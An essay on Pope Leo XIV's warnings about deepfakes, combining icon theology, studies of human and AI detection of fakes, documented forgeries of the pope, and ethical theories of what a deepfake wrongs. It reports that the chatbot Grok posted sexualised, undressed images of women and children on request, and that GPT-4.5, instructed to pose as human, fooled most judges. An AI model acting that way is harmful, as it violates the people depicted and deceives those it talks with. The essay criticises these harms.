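Christians argued at length about copied faces more than a thousand years before AI. In the eighth and ninth centuries, several Byzantine emperors banned religious pictures, and defenders of icons had to explain how a painted board was related to Christ or a saint. John of Damascus first answered the charge that the Bible forbids such images. He argued that nobody could depict God while God had no body, but God has since lived among people in the flesh, and so "I make an image of the God whom I see".

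John held that an image resembles its original, or prototype, "but with a certain difference". The difference is obvious in an icon, which is wood and paint. Theodore the Studite, an abbot in Constantinople who died in 826, defended icons in works such as *A Dogmatic Epistle on the Holy Icons* (English translation, 2021). He held that Christ and the icon share a likeness and a name, but not a nature. *Icon and Idol in the Iconology of Theodore the Stoudite* (2020) calls the relationship "homonymous" for this reason. People call the painting "Christ", just as people in Gregory's day called a portrait of a king "a king".

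John took from Basil the principle that "the honor given to the image is transferred to its prototype", so someone who kisses an icon of Christ is honouring Christ. *A Philosophy of Images* (2021) interprets Theodore's whole theory as a defence of the belief that a worshipper can encounter the person through the picture. John also applied the principle to living people, so that honour shown to a human being passes to God. The blog post *john of damascus* (2009) quotes his reasoning that we revere one another because God made us in his image.

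Contempt for an image presumably also passes to the person it shows. A man who tears up a photograph of his former wife is angry with her. Viewers who believe a deepfake of a woman direct their disgust at her, because the likeness and the name are hers, and a religious believer will think that the deepfake insults God as well.

Unlike an icon painter, who tries to show Christ as the Church believes he was, a forger keeps the likeness and invents the action. If Gregory's definition of an image applies here, the deepfake is an image of the woman's face but not of anything she did. Viewers despise her because it resembles her, although she has done nothing to deserve it. The forger also hides the difference between image and original, which is visible in an icon.

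Leo's claim that faces are sacred does not imply that imitating them is wrong. In the defence of icons, John treated the holiness of Christ's face as a reason to copy it, using "every kind of drawing, word, or color". Leo needs a further reason to object to a copy, such as deceit, contempt or the lack of consent.

Artificial persons fit this theory badly, because an icon must have a prototype. *Icon and Idol in the Iconology of Theodore the Stoudite* reports that Origen, a third-century theologian, thought an idol had no prototype. A virtual influencer has none either, so affection for one cannot pass to anybody.

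### What this leaves for people who do not believe

Leo XIV made the religious basis of his argument much more prominent on 22 May 2026, when he told participants in a Vatican conference on the message that "the true preservation of the face and voice of every individual" necessarily involves an encounter with Christ. He based this on *Gaudium et Spes*, a document of the Second Vatican Council, which teaches that the Son of God, by becoming man, united himself in some way with every human person. Leo concluded that the human heart cannot understand its own worth apart from Christ. He also said that digital literacy, which he had described in January mainly as critical thinking and the careful use of AI, must include "an education in the truth about God and about humanity".

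Taken literally, this would mean that an atheist cannot truly preserve anyone's face or voice, including her own. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith took a more open position in 2024, calling the principle of human dignity "fully recognizable even by reason alone", though it added that faith helps reason to see it. The two statements are compatible if reason can discover that every person has great worth, while only faith shows where that worth comes from and how far it extends. Leo's audience also matters, because he was speaking about the Church's mission to people brought together by two Vatican departments. In the January message, he also asks companies and legislators to act, and none of these requests depends on their meeting Christ.

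A non-believer can accept much of Leo's view. She can hold that people have worth regardless of their looks, speech or abilities. The United Nations affirmed this "inherent dignity" in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which does not mention God. She may also treat a face as almost sacred. Most people would refuse to use a dead stranger's body as a prop for a joke, even if they were sure nobody would find out.

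She does lose Leo's explanation that this worth is equal and permanent because God wills and loves each human being. If she bases this worth on reason or the capacity for love, she has to account for people who have lost both. She could instead follow the Dicastery and require only that someone belong to the human species, but then she has to explain why that species matters.

Leo makes the point in a way that demands less of such a reader in his encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that however efficient machines become, the centre of history remains "a human face that asks to be gazed upon". He is describing someone who wants another person's attention, which brings him closer to Levinas than his January message did. The description fits a scarred face as well as a beautiful one. A believer may connect it with the God who wanted interlocutors. Someone else may think of an old woman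 in a care home, hoping that her visitor will look up from his phone.

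## Can people still tell a real face or voice from an artificial one?

In the message, Leo XIV makes the factual claim that "it is becoming increasingly difficult to distinguish reality from fiction", and he says the same about telling human beings from bots. If people could still easily recognise artificial faces and voices, much of the harm he fears would not happen. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this ability many times since 2025, and their results vary more than the titles of their papers suggest.

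### How software makes a copy

Developers first train a model on very many faces or voices, so that it learns what they have in common. NaturalSpeech 2, a system for speech and singing, was trained on 44,000 hours of recordings, according to *When voices can be cloned*, a study of singers and AI. In one training method, one model produces fakes, a second learns to distinguish them from genuine examples, and each improves in response to the other. *A New Hermeneutics of Suspicion?* (Anderson 2022), an essay on deepfakes and theology, quotes the inventors' comparison of the two models to counterfeiters and police. Many newer image generators use diffusion instead. They learn to remove random noise that developers have added to pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a picture of a face that never existed.

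A model trained in either way can produce artificial people, but to copy a real person it also needs a description of that person. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that, for a voice, an encoder program reduces a recording to a list of numbers representing the speaker, and a decoder then turns new text into speech in a voice that fits the list. A few seconds to a few minutes of audio were already enough when *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) appeared. Face-copying software can work from photographs in a similar way, and some video generators need only one still picture, which they use as the first frame.

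Software can also use these lists to compare voices. Suppose one recording gives the list (0.6, 0.8) and another gives (0.8, 0.6). The usual measure, cosine similarity, multiplies the first numbers together and the second numbers together, adds the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. Both lists have length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. A bank whose system accepts any score above 0.9 would treat the two recordings as coming from the same speaker.

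The score measures how much two recordings resemble each other, so it cannot show who was speaking or whether a person was speaking at all. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used lists of 192 numbers to find the most similar-sounding other person for each of 220 speakers. These pairs had an average similarity of 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 would probably reject most strangers, but it gives much less protection against clones because cloning software is designed to produce a close match. The list also leaves out some qualities of a voice. A clone may have a singer's timbre without her phrasing, vibrato or sense of timing.

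### What people can detect

In a typical experiment, people see or hear a mix of genuine and artificial items and label each one. If half the items are genuine, guessing gives a score of 50%, but so does calling everything genuine, so it helps to score genuine and artificial items separately. People who cannot tell the difference will call both kinds "fake" equally often, so their two scores will add up to about 100%.

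Kim and Kim (2026) tested portraits in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, as did Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, as did Barrington and colleagues. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) and *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cover video. Half the items in each study were genuine.

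| Study | Artificial items | People | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Portraits from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 | 1,664 | 85% | 86% |
| Kramer and colleagues | Portraits from ChatGPT | 110 | 20% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Voice clones | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Invented voices | 50 | 59% | 81% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 300 | 61% | 67% |
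| Shykula and colleagues | Silent five-second videos | about 118 | 53% | 76% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 195 | 72% | 79% |

The two portrait studies produced completely conflicting results, although both used portraits that ChatGPT made from photographs in the same public collection. Differences in how the pictures were prepared probably explain much of the conflict. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each artificial portrait until it looked more like its genuine counterpart. Kim and Kim found that people who relied on texture, or on a painting-like appearance, scored higher, and such adjustments could hide both clues. Kim and Kim's participants also had four practice rounds in which they learned the right answer. Victims of fraud get no such practice, and a swindler can adjust a picture in a few minutes.

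Kramer and colleagues then used ChatGPT to make pictures of celebrities, and concluded that viewers could not distinguish these from real photographs either, even though they knew the faces. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 participants on deliberately difficult pictures from the image generator Midjourney, and they were right 54% of the time.

Accuracy also varies widely between people. Among Kim and Kim's participants, it fell by about six percentage points for every ten years of age on phones, but by only about two on computers. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found that 36 "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, outperformed a typical sample by 15%. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found the same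 advantage in a larger group. Kim and Kim's more confident participants tended to be more accurate, but the link was moderate on phones and weaker on computers. In its account of Dunn's work, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), UNSW warns that misplaced confidence could make people easier to defraud. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were just as confident about deepfakes as about genuine videos, although they judged the deepfakes less accurately.

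Training can help people spot artificial faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, taught people to look for flaws such as badly formed teeth, overly smooth skin and hair that merges with the face. Most groups improved, and the 342 people who came back five months later had not become significantly less accurate. With voices, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that a short course of training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

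In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners did little better than guess when judging whether cloned voices were real, but did much better with voices that software had invented. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, including the human ones, so listeners lacked clues that a real telephone call might contain. In a study by Barrington and colleagues, listeners did better when clips were longer or when the speaker was talking freely instead of reading aloud.

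Barrington and colleagues also asked 304 other people whether two clips came from the same speaker. This question is closer to the trust Leo worries about, because a fraudulent call works only if the listener thinks she knows the caller. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same" about 80% of the time. A typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same" to everything.

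None of these listeners knew the speakers, so the experiments do not settle whether a mother could tell a clone of her daughter's voice from the real one. She knows the voice well and might notice a wrong intonation at once. But she has also heard it changed by colds, tears and bad telephone lines, so she may be used to overlooking differences. Kramer and colleagues describe the same uncertainty about familiar faces, since knowing a face could make people either more sensitive to errors or more tolerant of variation.

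In the video study by Shykula and colleagues, participants recognised 52.6% of artificial videos as fake and mistakenly called 24% of genuine ones fake. They were therefore more than twice as likely to suspect an artificial video as a genuine one, and they were right about 64% of the time across both kinds. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as near chance and subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The subtitle fits some generators better than others. When the open-source model LTX 2.3 began with the first frame of a real video, participants recognised its clips as fake 25% of the time, almost the same rate at which they called genuine videos fake. They recognised about three quarters of the clips from xAI's Grok Imagine. The clips were also silent and five seconds long, whereas viewers at home can usually hear sound and watch for longer.

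### Is it becoming harder?

Leo's claim is about a trend, so a single score cannot confirm it. The best evidence for it comes from a video study by Shykula and colleagues. The same people judged clips from the newest generators and from two collections that consist largely of face swaps and animated faces. They recognised 74.5% of the fakes in one collection and 69.8% in the other, but only 52.6% of those from the newest generators. Their accuracy on genuine videos hardly differed.

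The comparison is rougher for voices. Earlier experiments summarised by Barrington and colleagues used less advanced cloning software and mostly found accuracy between 70% and 80%. Listeners in Barrington's own study averaged about 64%, and those in Lavan's about 52%. The tasks differed, so the exact size of the decline means little, but its direction matches what Leo describes.

Artificial still pictures of faces are not clearly getting harder to spot. Guo and colleagues tested 524 people on images from five generators released between 2020 and 2025 and found that those from newer generators were not necessarily harder to detect. A 2024 review of 56 papers found that people detected deepfakes at close to chance overall, so Kim and Kim's 85% looks like an improvement. People may be learning to recognize artificial portraits as they see more of them, or Kim and Kim's task may have been easier.

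### Telling a chatbot from a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with hidden partners and tries to identify the machine. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of it for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to choose the human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

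An older model, GPT-4o, won only 21% of the time without such instructions, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. So how human a chatbot seems depends partly on its operator's instructions. Chatbots have improved greatly since GPT-4.5, so the result probably understates what an operator could now achieve in a short conversation.

The judges also had advantages that someone scrolling through a feed lacks. They knew one partner was a machine, they could ask anything, and they had a real person to compare it with. Anderson observes that people online face many Turing tests at once and give each very little attention. This part of Leo's factual premise is well supported, at least for short written exchanges with strangers.

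### What detectors add

If people struggle to spot fakes, software might do it for them. But an accurate detector's warnings can still be wrong most of the time, because in most places genuine recordings greatly outnumber fakes. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 clips are fake, and that a detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It flags 45 of the fakes, but also 95 of the 950 genuine clips, so about two thirds of its 140 warnings are wrong. It is more reliable when it passes a clip, since only 5 of the 860 clips it passes are fake.

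General-purpose AI models have recently become better than most people at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models on the pictures that human participants had judged. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, against 88.5% for people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 fakes it was shown, but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs artificial.

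At these rates, Claude Fable 5 would flag all 50 fakes in a collection of 1,000 pictures, along with about 216 genuine ones. GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 13% of fakes but wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of real photographs, so it would flag 44 fakes and 14 genuine pictures. Someone deciding whether to publish a photograph would therefore learn much more from GPT-5.6 Sol's warning. Kim and colleagues also found that many models gave unstable answers. Across all 19 models, about one answer in four changed when the researchers repeated the test with different practice pictures.

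These portraits came from generators available in July 2025, and detectors can fail on newer material. Shykula and colleagues tested nine specialised detectors trained on older deepfakes. They mainly measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine clip, for which guessing would score 50%. One detector fell from 94% on the older deepfakes to 50% on the new videos, and the best reached only 70% on the new videos. Retraining the best detector on one of the new generators raised its score to at least 93% for three commercial generators, but retraining it on another new generator lowered its average. *HumanForge* (2026) describes a detector that was right almost 99% of the time on videos from Kling, a generator it had trained on, but exactly 50% of the time on videos from most others.

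People and software also make different mistakes. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on older fakes. A detector classified 97% of face pictures correctly, while 2,203 students classified 49% correctly. On video, another 1,901 students scored 63% and the software scored 49%, labelling 86% of genuine clips as fake. Several of Shykula's detectors did relatively well on the LTX clips that people could not distinguish from real footage. A person and a detector together might therefore catch more fakes than either alone, as long as the person has a way to settle disagreements between them.

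### Genuine recordings that people reject

People also mistake real recordings for fakes. Lavan and colleagues found this while studying something else. One group of 50 listeners heard 40 human voices mixed with invented AI voices, and labelled the human voices "human" 81% of the time. A second group heard the same 40 recordings mixed with voice clones, and labelled them "human" only 62% of the time. The researchers think the convincing clones made listeners second-guess themselves.

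The drop of 19 percentage points is large, but half the voices in the experiment were artificial and the listeners knew that some were. Few people expect artificial voices on their telephone calls, so the effect in ordinary life is probably smaller. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a study of 100 people, is closer to everyday viewing. One group first watched AI-generated videos and the other watched human-made videos, then both groups watched human-made ones. The paper concludes that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic videos.

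A politician caught on camera may try to exploit such doubts. Researchers call the benefit of falsely claiming that real evidence is fake the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. Claiming that the story was misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen a video.

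In those experiments, people still believed video more than a politician's denial. But the experiments predate today's video generators, and the result might be different now that viewers know how easily anyone can make a convincing clip. Anderson quotes Aviv Ovadya, a misinformation expert, who thinks that people who spread disinformation want the public "to question everything". On that view, they don't need any particular fake to succeed.

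### Do deepfakes endanger knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings keep witnesses honest as well as informing viewers. A recording can settle a dispute about what someone said, and people who know one may exist are more careful to tell the truth. If recordings lose this authority, people will have less reason to trust one another's word, even about events that nobody filmed.

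Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks such fears are exaggerated. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), he argues that trust in recordings has always depended on social norms about how people make, edit and share them. Photographs have never guaranteed the truth on their own. Victorian photographers combined negatives to produce scenes that never took place, and Stalin's censors removed disgraced officials from official pictures. Habgood-Coote accepts that deepfakes cause problems, but he sees these as part of a wider social problem in how people organise the pursuit of knowledge. He also thinks proposed remedies have relied too much on technology.

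His argument weakens the link between the laboratory results and Leo's conclusion. An experiment removes almost everything that people normally use to judge a recording. A viewer at home usually knows which newspaper published a video, whether other reporters were present, and whether the person in it has denied that it is real. If a newsroom checks its material carefully, its readers do not need to be good at spotting artificial faces.

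But it works less well for private communication. When a son telephones his father, no editor has checked the call, and the main evidence of who is speaking is often the voice, which can be cloned. Faking has also become much cheaper. Barrington and colleagues recount how an American political consultant had a fake recording of President Biden sent to thousands of voters in 2024. The man who made the audio received $150 and used a service that costs as little as $5 a month. Stalin's retouchers, by contrast, needed skill and time for every picture. The old norms can survive an occasional forgery more easily than a large number of cheap ones.

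Anderson approaches the problem as a theologian. In the Gospel of John, Thomas refuses to believe that Jesus has risen until he sees him, and Jesus then blesses those who believe without having seen. Anderson asks about someone who sees and still does not believe. Christians, he writes, already know that appearances can mislead. They find Christ in bread and wine, and they believe that God was present in a man who died on a cross.

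He does not conclude that Christians should doubt everything they see. He follows the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued that universal doubt is a pretence, since nobody can suspend all their beliefs at once, and that real doubt needs a particular reason. Someone who distrusted every recording would also be unable to act. Anderson thinks people can at best learn when to be suspicious. This fits the fact that when fakes are rare, an oversensitive detector or an overly suspicious viewer will mostly flag genuine recordings.

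Anderson also borrows the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea that nobody perceives another person's mind directly. People meet one another through a body, a voice or a moving image. Anderson compares these to the veil in the Song of Songs, which hides the beloved but still lets her lover see her eyes. A critic who tore away every veil to find the truth would have no way left to meet anyone. This is close to Leo's belief that a face and a voice reveal a person, and it explains why general suspicion would be a loss even if it prevented every fraud. Leo himself lists "mistrust, confusion, and insecurity" among the dangers of disinformation.

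As a remedy, Anderson proposes a kind of fasting from images: spending less time on social media and giving closer, more sympathetic attention to fewer people. He suggests that congregations might even return to communicating online by text. He wrote this in 2022, before ChatGPT, and Jones and Bergen's experiment has since shown how easily a machine can pass for a person in writing. Sympathetic attention can also mislead, because a reader who looks patiently for the person behind a message may think they have found one even when a chatbot wrote it. Anderson partly acknowledges this when he writes that empathy can coax "digital simulacra to life".

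## What wrong does a deepfake do to the person it copies?

In the official English translation of his message, Leo XIV warns that AI can deceive people by "usurping our faces and voices". A usurper gives orders that only the rightful king may give. Similarly, a woman whose face somebody copies may lose a power that normally belongs to her alone, the power to speak and act as herself. The Italian verb, *appropriandosi*, is closer to theft, which fits less well because a thief deprives the owner of the thing he stole, and she still has her face.

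His warning about fraud, cyberbullying and deepfakes that violate people's privacy and intimacy covers acts that wrong people in quite different ways:

- A forger can put false statements in someone's mouth.
- He can take away her control over how she appears to others, even if he shows her doing nothing discreditable.
- He can humiliate her sexually.
- He can use her face or voice to defraud other people, such as her parents.
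- He can damage the trust between people who know each other, because they can no longer rely on a familiar face or voice.

Forgers have done most of these things to Leo himself, and the fakes are well documented. He is not a typical victim, because he has a communications department and a worldwide audience for his denials.

### The fakes of Pope Leo

Four days after his election in May 2025, Leo met journalists. Someone altered his lip movements in footage of the event to match AI-generated speech, then posted a 36-minute video in which he seems to answer a letter from Ibrahim Traoré, the army captain who has ruled Burkina Faso since a coup in 2022. The fake Leo says he hears "the righteous cry of a continent long wounded" in Traoré's voice, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). Catholic World Report's *Vatican struggles against spread of ‘deepfake’ images of Pope Leo XIV* (2025) reports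 that the video received at least a million views before YouTube closed the account.

The forger made Leo appear to give a political endorsement, which wronged both him and the viewers who believed it. A disclaimer the forger added underneath a long block of text called the video "a work of fiction". If every viewer had read that first, nobody would have been misled about Leo's opinions, but the video would still have used his face and voice for 36 minutes to promote a ruler he had not endorsed. That seems a smaller wrong, but still a wrong. DW reports that Traoré's supporters have also used the likenesses of Rihanna, Beyoncé and Justin Bieber, and a famous voice can attract attention to a cause even when listeners doubt that it is genuine.

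People can spread falsehoods about the pope without copying him. A post on X with more than 12 million views claimed that Leo had deliberately looked away from an LGBTQ flag. The footage was genuine, but the flag was an Italian peace flag, and he had turned away before it came into view. In autumn 2026 a Russian campaign called Matrioska circulated invented news reports in the style of Agence France-Presse and *Corriere della Sera*. IDMO's *La Russia diffonde notizie false sul Papa per screditare i leader europei* (2026) describes one in which the pope's secretary called on President Macron of France to resign, supposedly on Leo's behalf. Leo can deny a report like that as a stranger's claim, but only a copy makes him appear to be the source of the falsehood, so when he denies a deepfake he seems to contradict himself.

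By September 2025 the Vatican's Dicastery for Communication had reported hundreds of accounts, mostly on YouTube, for posting fake videos of Leo. Most of the videos had no more than a few hundred views, but one about the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk reached 445,000 in a week. The Dicastery was receiving dozens of reports a day and said in its newsletter that it was "impossible to publicly refute each and every one of them".

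Some of these videos announced Leo's resignation, while others contained plausible reflections on the Eucharist. A fake sermon that says only what Leo believes is harder to judge, because it does not slander him and some Catholics may have found it helpful. But preaching involves deciding what to say to a particular congregation and taking responsibility for it, and Leo had done neither. A clear label would remove most of this wrong, because the video would then be someone's guess at what the pope might say. The technology ethicist Brian Green, quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *AI-generated Pope Sermons Flood YouTube, TikTok*, also sees a practical danger in harmless sermons. They can build trust in a channel whose owner later has the pope say something outrageous, and they make "whatever he actually says less believable".

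In June 2025, AI-generated pictures showed Leo falling down the steps outside St Peter's Basilica. An acquaintance saw them and asked him whether he was all right. Leo later told the journalist Elise Ann Allen that the pictures were "so good that they thought it was me". The pictures did not hurt his reputation, because falling over is nobody's fault. But they alarmed someone who knew him and trusted the look of a familiar face, which makes this incident the closest of all to the theme of his message. If nobody had believed the pictures, they would have been a mild indignity of the kind newspaper cartoonists regularly inflict on popes.

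The main victims of another group of videos were the viewers. *Fake videos of Pope Leo target elderly Catholics* (Edwards, 2026) describes a YouTube channel that combined real pictures of Leo with AI-generated ones. In a video called "5 people you must stay away from in old age", the pope supposedly meets Dorothy, a tired 78-year-old in Pennsylvania whose family puts her down, and advises her to keep such relatives out of her life. After seven months the channel had more than 20,000 subscribers and 700,000 views, and Edwards estimates that it could earn its owners about 400 dollars a month. The channel did not ask viewers for money, as fraudsters usually do, but a lonely woman who took the advice might stop answering her daughter's calls. The owners also wronged Leo by using old people's trust in him to turn them against their families. Both wrongs depend almost entirely on viewers not knowing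 that the stories were invented.

On 11 October 2026 Leo announced that doctors had found a nodule in his lung, and surgeons in Rome operated two days later, according to PBS News' *Pope Leo undergoes successful surgery to remove lung nodule, Vatican says* (2026). The Vatican then confirmed that he had lung cancer. *Papst Leo XIV.: Kollaps-Bilder sind KI-Fälschungen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that Facebook pages soon showed AI-generated pictures of him collapsing in St Peter's Square. One carried a visible AI label, but the text beside it began like urgent news.

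Other fakes were presented as the first pictures of Leo after the operation. Spanish fact-checkers found a hidden AI watermark in them, according to Crónica Central's *Son falsas las primeras imágenes del papa León XIV difundidas como reales* (2026). The Italian Catholic weekly Famiglia Cristiana objected in *Il Papa della Magnifica Humanitas in ospedale* (2026) that such pictures gave the impression that someone had violated the pope's privacy.

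Strictly speaking, the people who made the pictures disclosed nothing, because they had not been in Leo's hospital room and knew nothing about it. But Leo had been choosing what to show of his illness. He announced the nodule himself, and the genuine photographs released on 16 October showed him celebrating Mass in the hospital (Pérez, 2026, *Difunden primeras fotos del papa tras su operación*). The forgers ignored that choice and showed the public invented scenes of him as a patient. Clearly labelling the pictures as fake would only partly remove this wrong, because even an admitted fake makes a spectacle of a sick man.

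In 1996 John Paul II forbade anyone to photograph a pope on his deathbed or after his death without special permission, a rule that Euronews (2025) mentioned when fake hospital pictures of Pope Francis were circulating. A generated image is not a photograph, so it would not break the letter of this rule. But the rule probably exists because a very sick man cannot prepare himself to be looked at, and that reason applies to generated images too. When the Vatican released a genuine photograph of Francis in the hospital chapel, conspiracy theorists on social media called it a fake, so he also could not reliably show himself when he wanted to.

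### Sexual deepfakes

In November 2026, during Leo's tour of Latin America, an AI-generated picture of him closely embracing a woman spread on social media, according to Colos (2026) in *Es falsa la imagen que muestra al papa León XIV*. The insinuation is unpleasant for a celibate priest, but mild compared with what forgers do to many women and children.

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. In some of those countries, this was one child in 25, or about one per classroom.

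UNICEF's report followed an international scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around the turn of the year, users had begun replying to photographs women had posted of themselves and asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the altered pictures in the same conversation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, citing reports of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, two days after Leo published his message.

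Hardly anyone can have been deceived, because the original photograph, the request and the result were all visible in one place. Readers would have learned nothing new from a label saying "made with AI". The women were still wronged, because strangers had made sexual pictures of them without asking and displayed the pictures to the women, their friends and anyone else who was reading.

Leo's advice to protect one's photographs would not have helped these women much either. Most people have ordinary pictures of themselves online, and following the advice strictly would mean withdrawing from public life, which is often what the abuser wants. After a fake pornographic video of her spread in India in 2018, the journalist Rana Ayyub wrote that she had become more cautious about what she posted and begun to censor herself.

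Clare McGlynn and colleagues (2021), in *"It's Torture for the Soul"*, interviewed 75 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand about sexual images that others had taken, made or shared without consent. Many said the experience divided their lives into a before and an after. They lived knowing the images could reappear at any time, and some withdrew from friends and the internet. The study covers both genuine and fake images, so it does not show whether fakes are easier to bear, but the fear that an image will reappear does not depend on whether it is genuine.

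A man might also make a sexual deepfake of a colleague, watch it alone and delete it. She never finds out, and nobody believes anything false about her. The philosopher Carl Öhman discusses this case in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020). Most people think the man does wrong, but they also think he may have whatever sexual fantasies he likes, and it is hard to say how a private video differs from a private fantasy. Öhman finds no good answer when the case is considered in isolation. He thinks the difference appears at the level of society, where sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly depict women and help to keep them in a lower position. This explains why the practice is bad, but it makes the colleague almost incidental, and many people would say that the man has wronged her in particular.

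### Three secular accounts

Philosophers have tried to say what these wrongs have in common, or at least which of them are unique to deepfakes. The video about Traoré is a good test of their theories because people believed it, and we can easily imagine a version that deceives nobody.

Adrienne de Ruiter argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021) that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. She asks whether the person depicted would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The distinctive wrong, in her view, is using data from someone's face or voice to portray them in ways they would object to. She thinks people have a moral right to protection against such manipulation of their realistic digital likeness because face and voice are closely tied to identity.

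The Traoré video fails each of de Ruiter's tests. It deceived people, its purpose was propaganda, and the Vatican's own news service published a correction. If every viewer had read the disclaimer, no one would have been deceived, but Leo would still have objected, so de Ruiter can explain why some wrong remains. Her theory is also right about Grok. Its weakness is that people object to many things. A corrupt minister would object to an accurate re-enactment of the meeting where he took a bribe, and his objection should not count for much. De Ruiter can appeal to the maker's intention here, but then the person's wishes no longer determine whether the deepfake is wrong.

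*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), by Regina Rini and Leah Cohen, describes harms that go beyond deceiving an audience. One concerns pornography that joins one woman's face to another woman's body. This creates a character who is neither of them and can never refuse anything, so the forger treats both women as parts.

Another is what they call "illocutionary wronging". An illocutionary act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising, apologising or denying. The victim of a deepfake has to deny, explain or correct it, which she would rather not have had to do. Leo had not chosen to speak about Traoré. Once the video became popular, the Vatican had to say that he had not praised him, and in Burkina Faso such a denial could easily sound like criticism. The Dicastery's complaint about the time it spends on fake accounts describes the same harm on a larger scale.

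This also explains why exposing a fake doesn't undo it, since exposing it is part of the harm to the victim. But if everyone had known from the start that the Traoré video was fiction, the Vatican would have had nothing to deny, and there would be little wrong with the video according to this part of Rini and Cohen's theory.

They also imagine someone altering so many recordings of a person's life that she begins to doubt her own memory, which they call "panoptic gaslighting". This is a remote danger for a pope, because many other people record and remember his days. It would be worse for an isolated person whose controlling partner looks after the family's photographs and videos.

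On a third view, a likeness is an asset, and copying it without permission is taking what belongs to someone else. John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that every man has a property in his own person. In 1953 an American court recognised a "right of publicity" in the commercial value of a person's photograph, in a dispute between chewing-gum companies over pictures of baseball players. The case against the Traoré video is strongest on this view, because a disclaimer doesn't change whether something was taken. The view also fits the YouTube channel for elderly Catholics, whose owners profited from someone else's famous face.

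Treating a face as property makes it hard to measure what the victim loses. Leo would not have charged Traoré a fee. A schoolgirl's face has no market value, so she would seem to lose less from a sexual fake than a film star loses from an unauthorised advertisement. A defender can reply that trespassing on a worthless field is still trespassing. That shows that the girl is wronged, but it makes the wrong seem as minor as borrowing a bicycle without asking. It is also unclear which of two identical twins would own the face they share. Finally, property can be licensed or sold, but Leo refused to authorise an artificial version of himself at any price.

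Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis had already rejected this approach in *The Right to Privacy* (1890), written when cheap cameras and gossip columns were new. They argued that the law protected unpublished letters and private pictures on the basis of an "inviolate personality" rather than property. The English translation's "usurping" describes this kind of wrong better than the Italian original does, because the forger of the Traoré video spoke in Leo's place without taking anything that belonged to him.

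### "The very grammar of the human encounter"

Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, who heads the Vatican's department for culture and education, proposed a different answer at a conference on Leo's message in Rome on 21 May 2026. He said that when a deepfake "lends a person's face to words they have never spoken", it alters "the very grammar of the human encounter". Adibuah (2026) reports the remark in *Vatican warns that AI ‘deepfakes’ threaten the human experience*.

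Meetings between people have a grammar, a set of rules they follow without thinking and that let them understand one another. One rule is that the person whose face and voice I perceive is the one speaking to me, and can answer for what is said. In the Traoré video, the fake Leo declares, "I have read your words not once, but many times". Early Christian readers of the Bible used to ask who was really speaking in a passage. Here no one is, because the "I" refers neither to Leo, who had read nothing, nor to the forger. A viewer who wants to reply has nobody to reply to.

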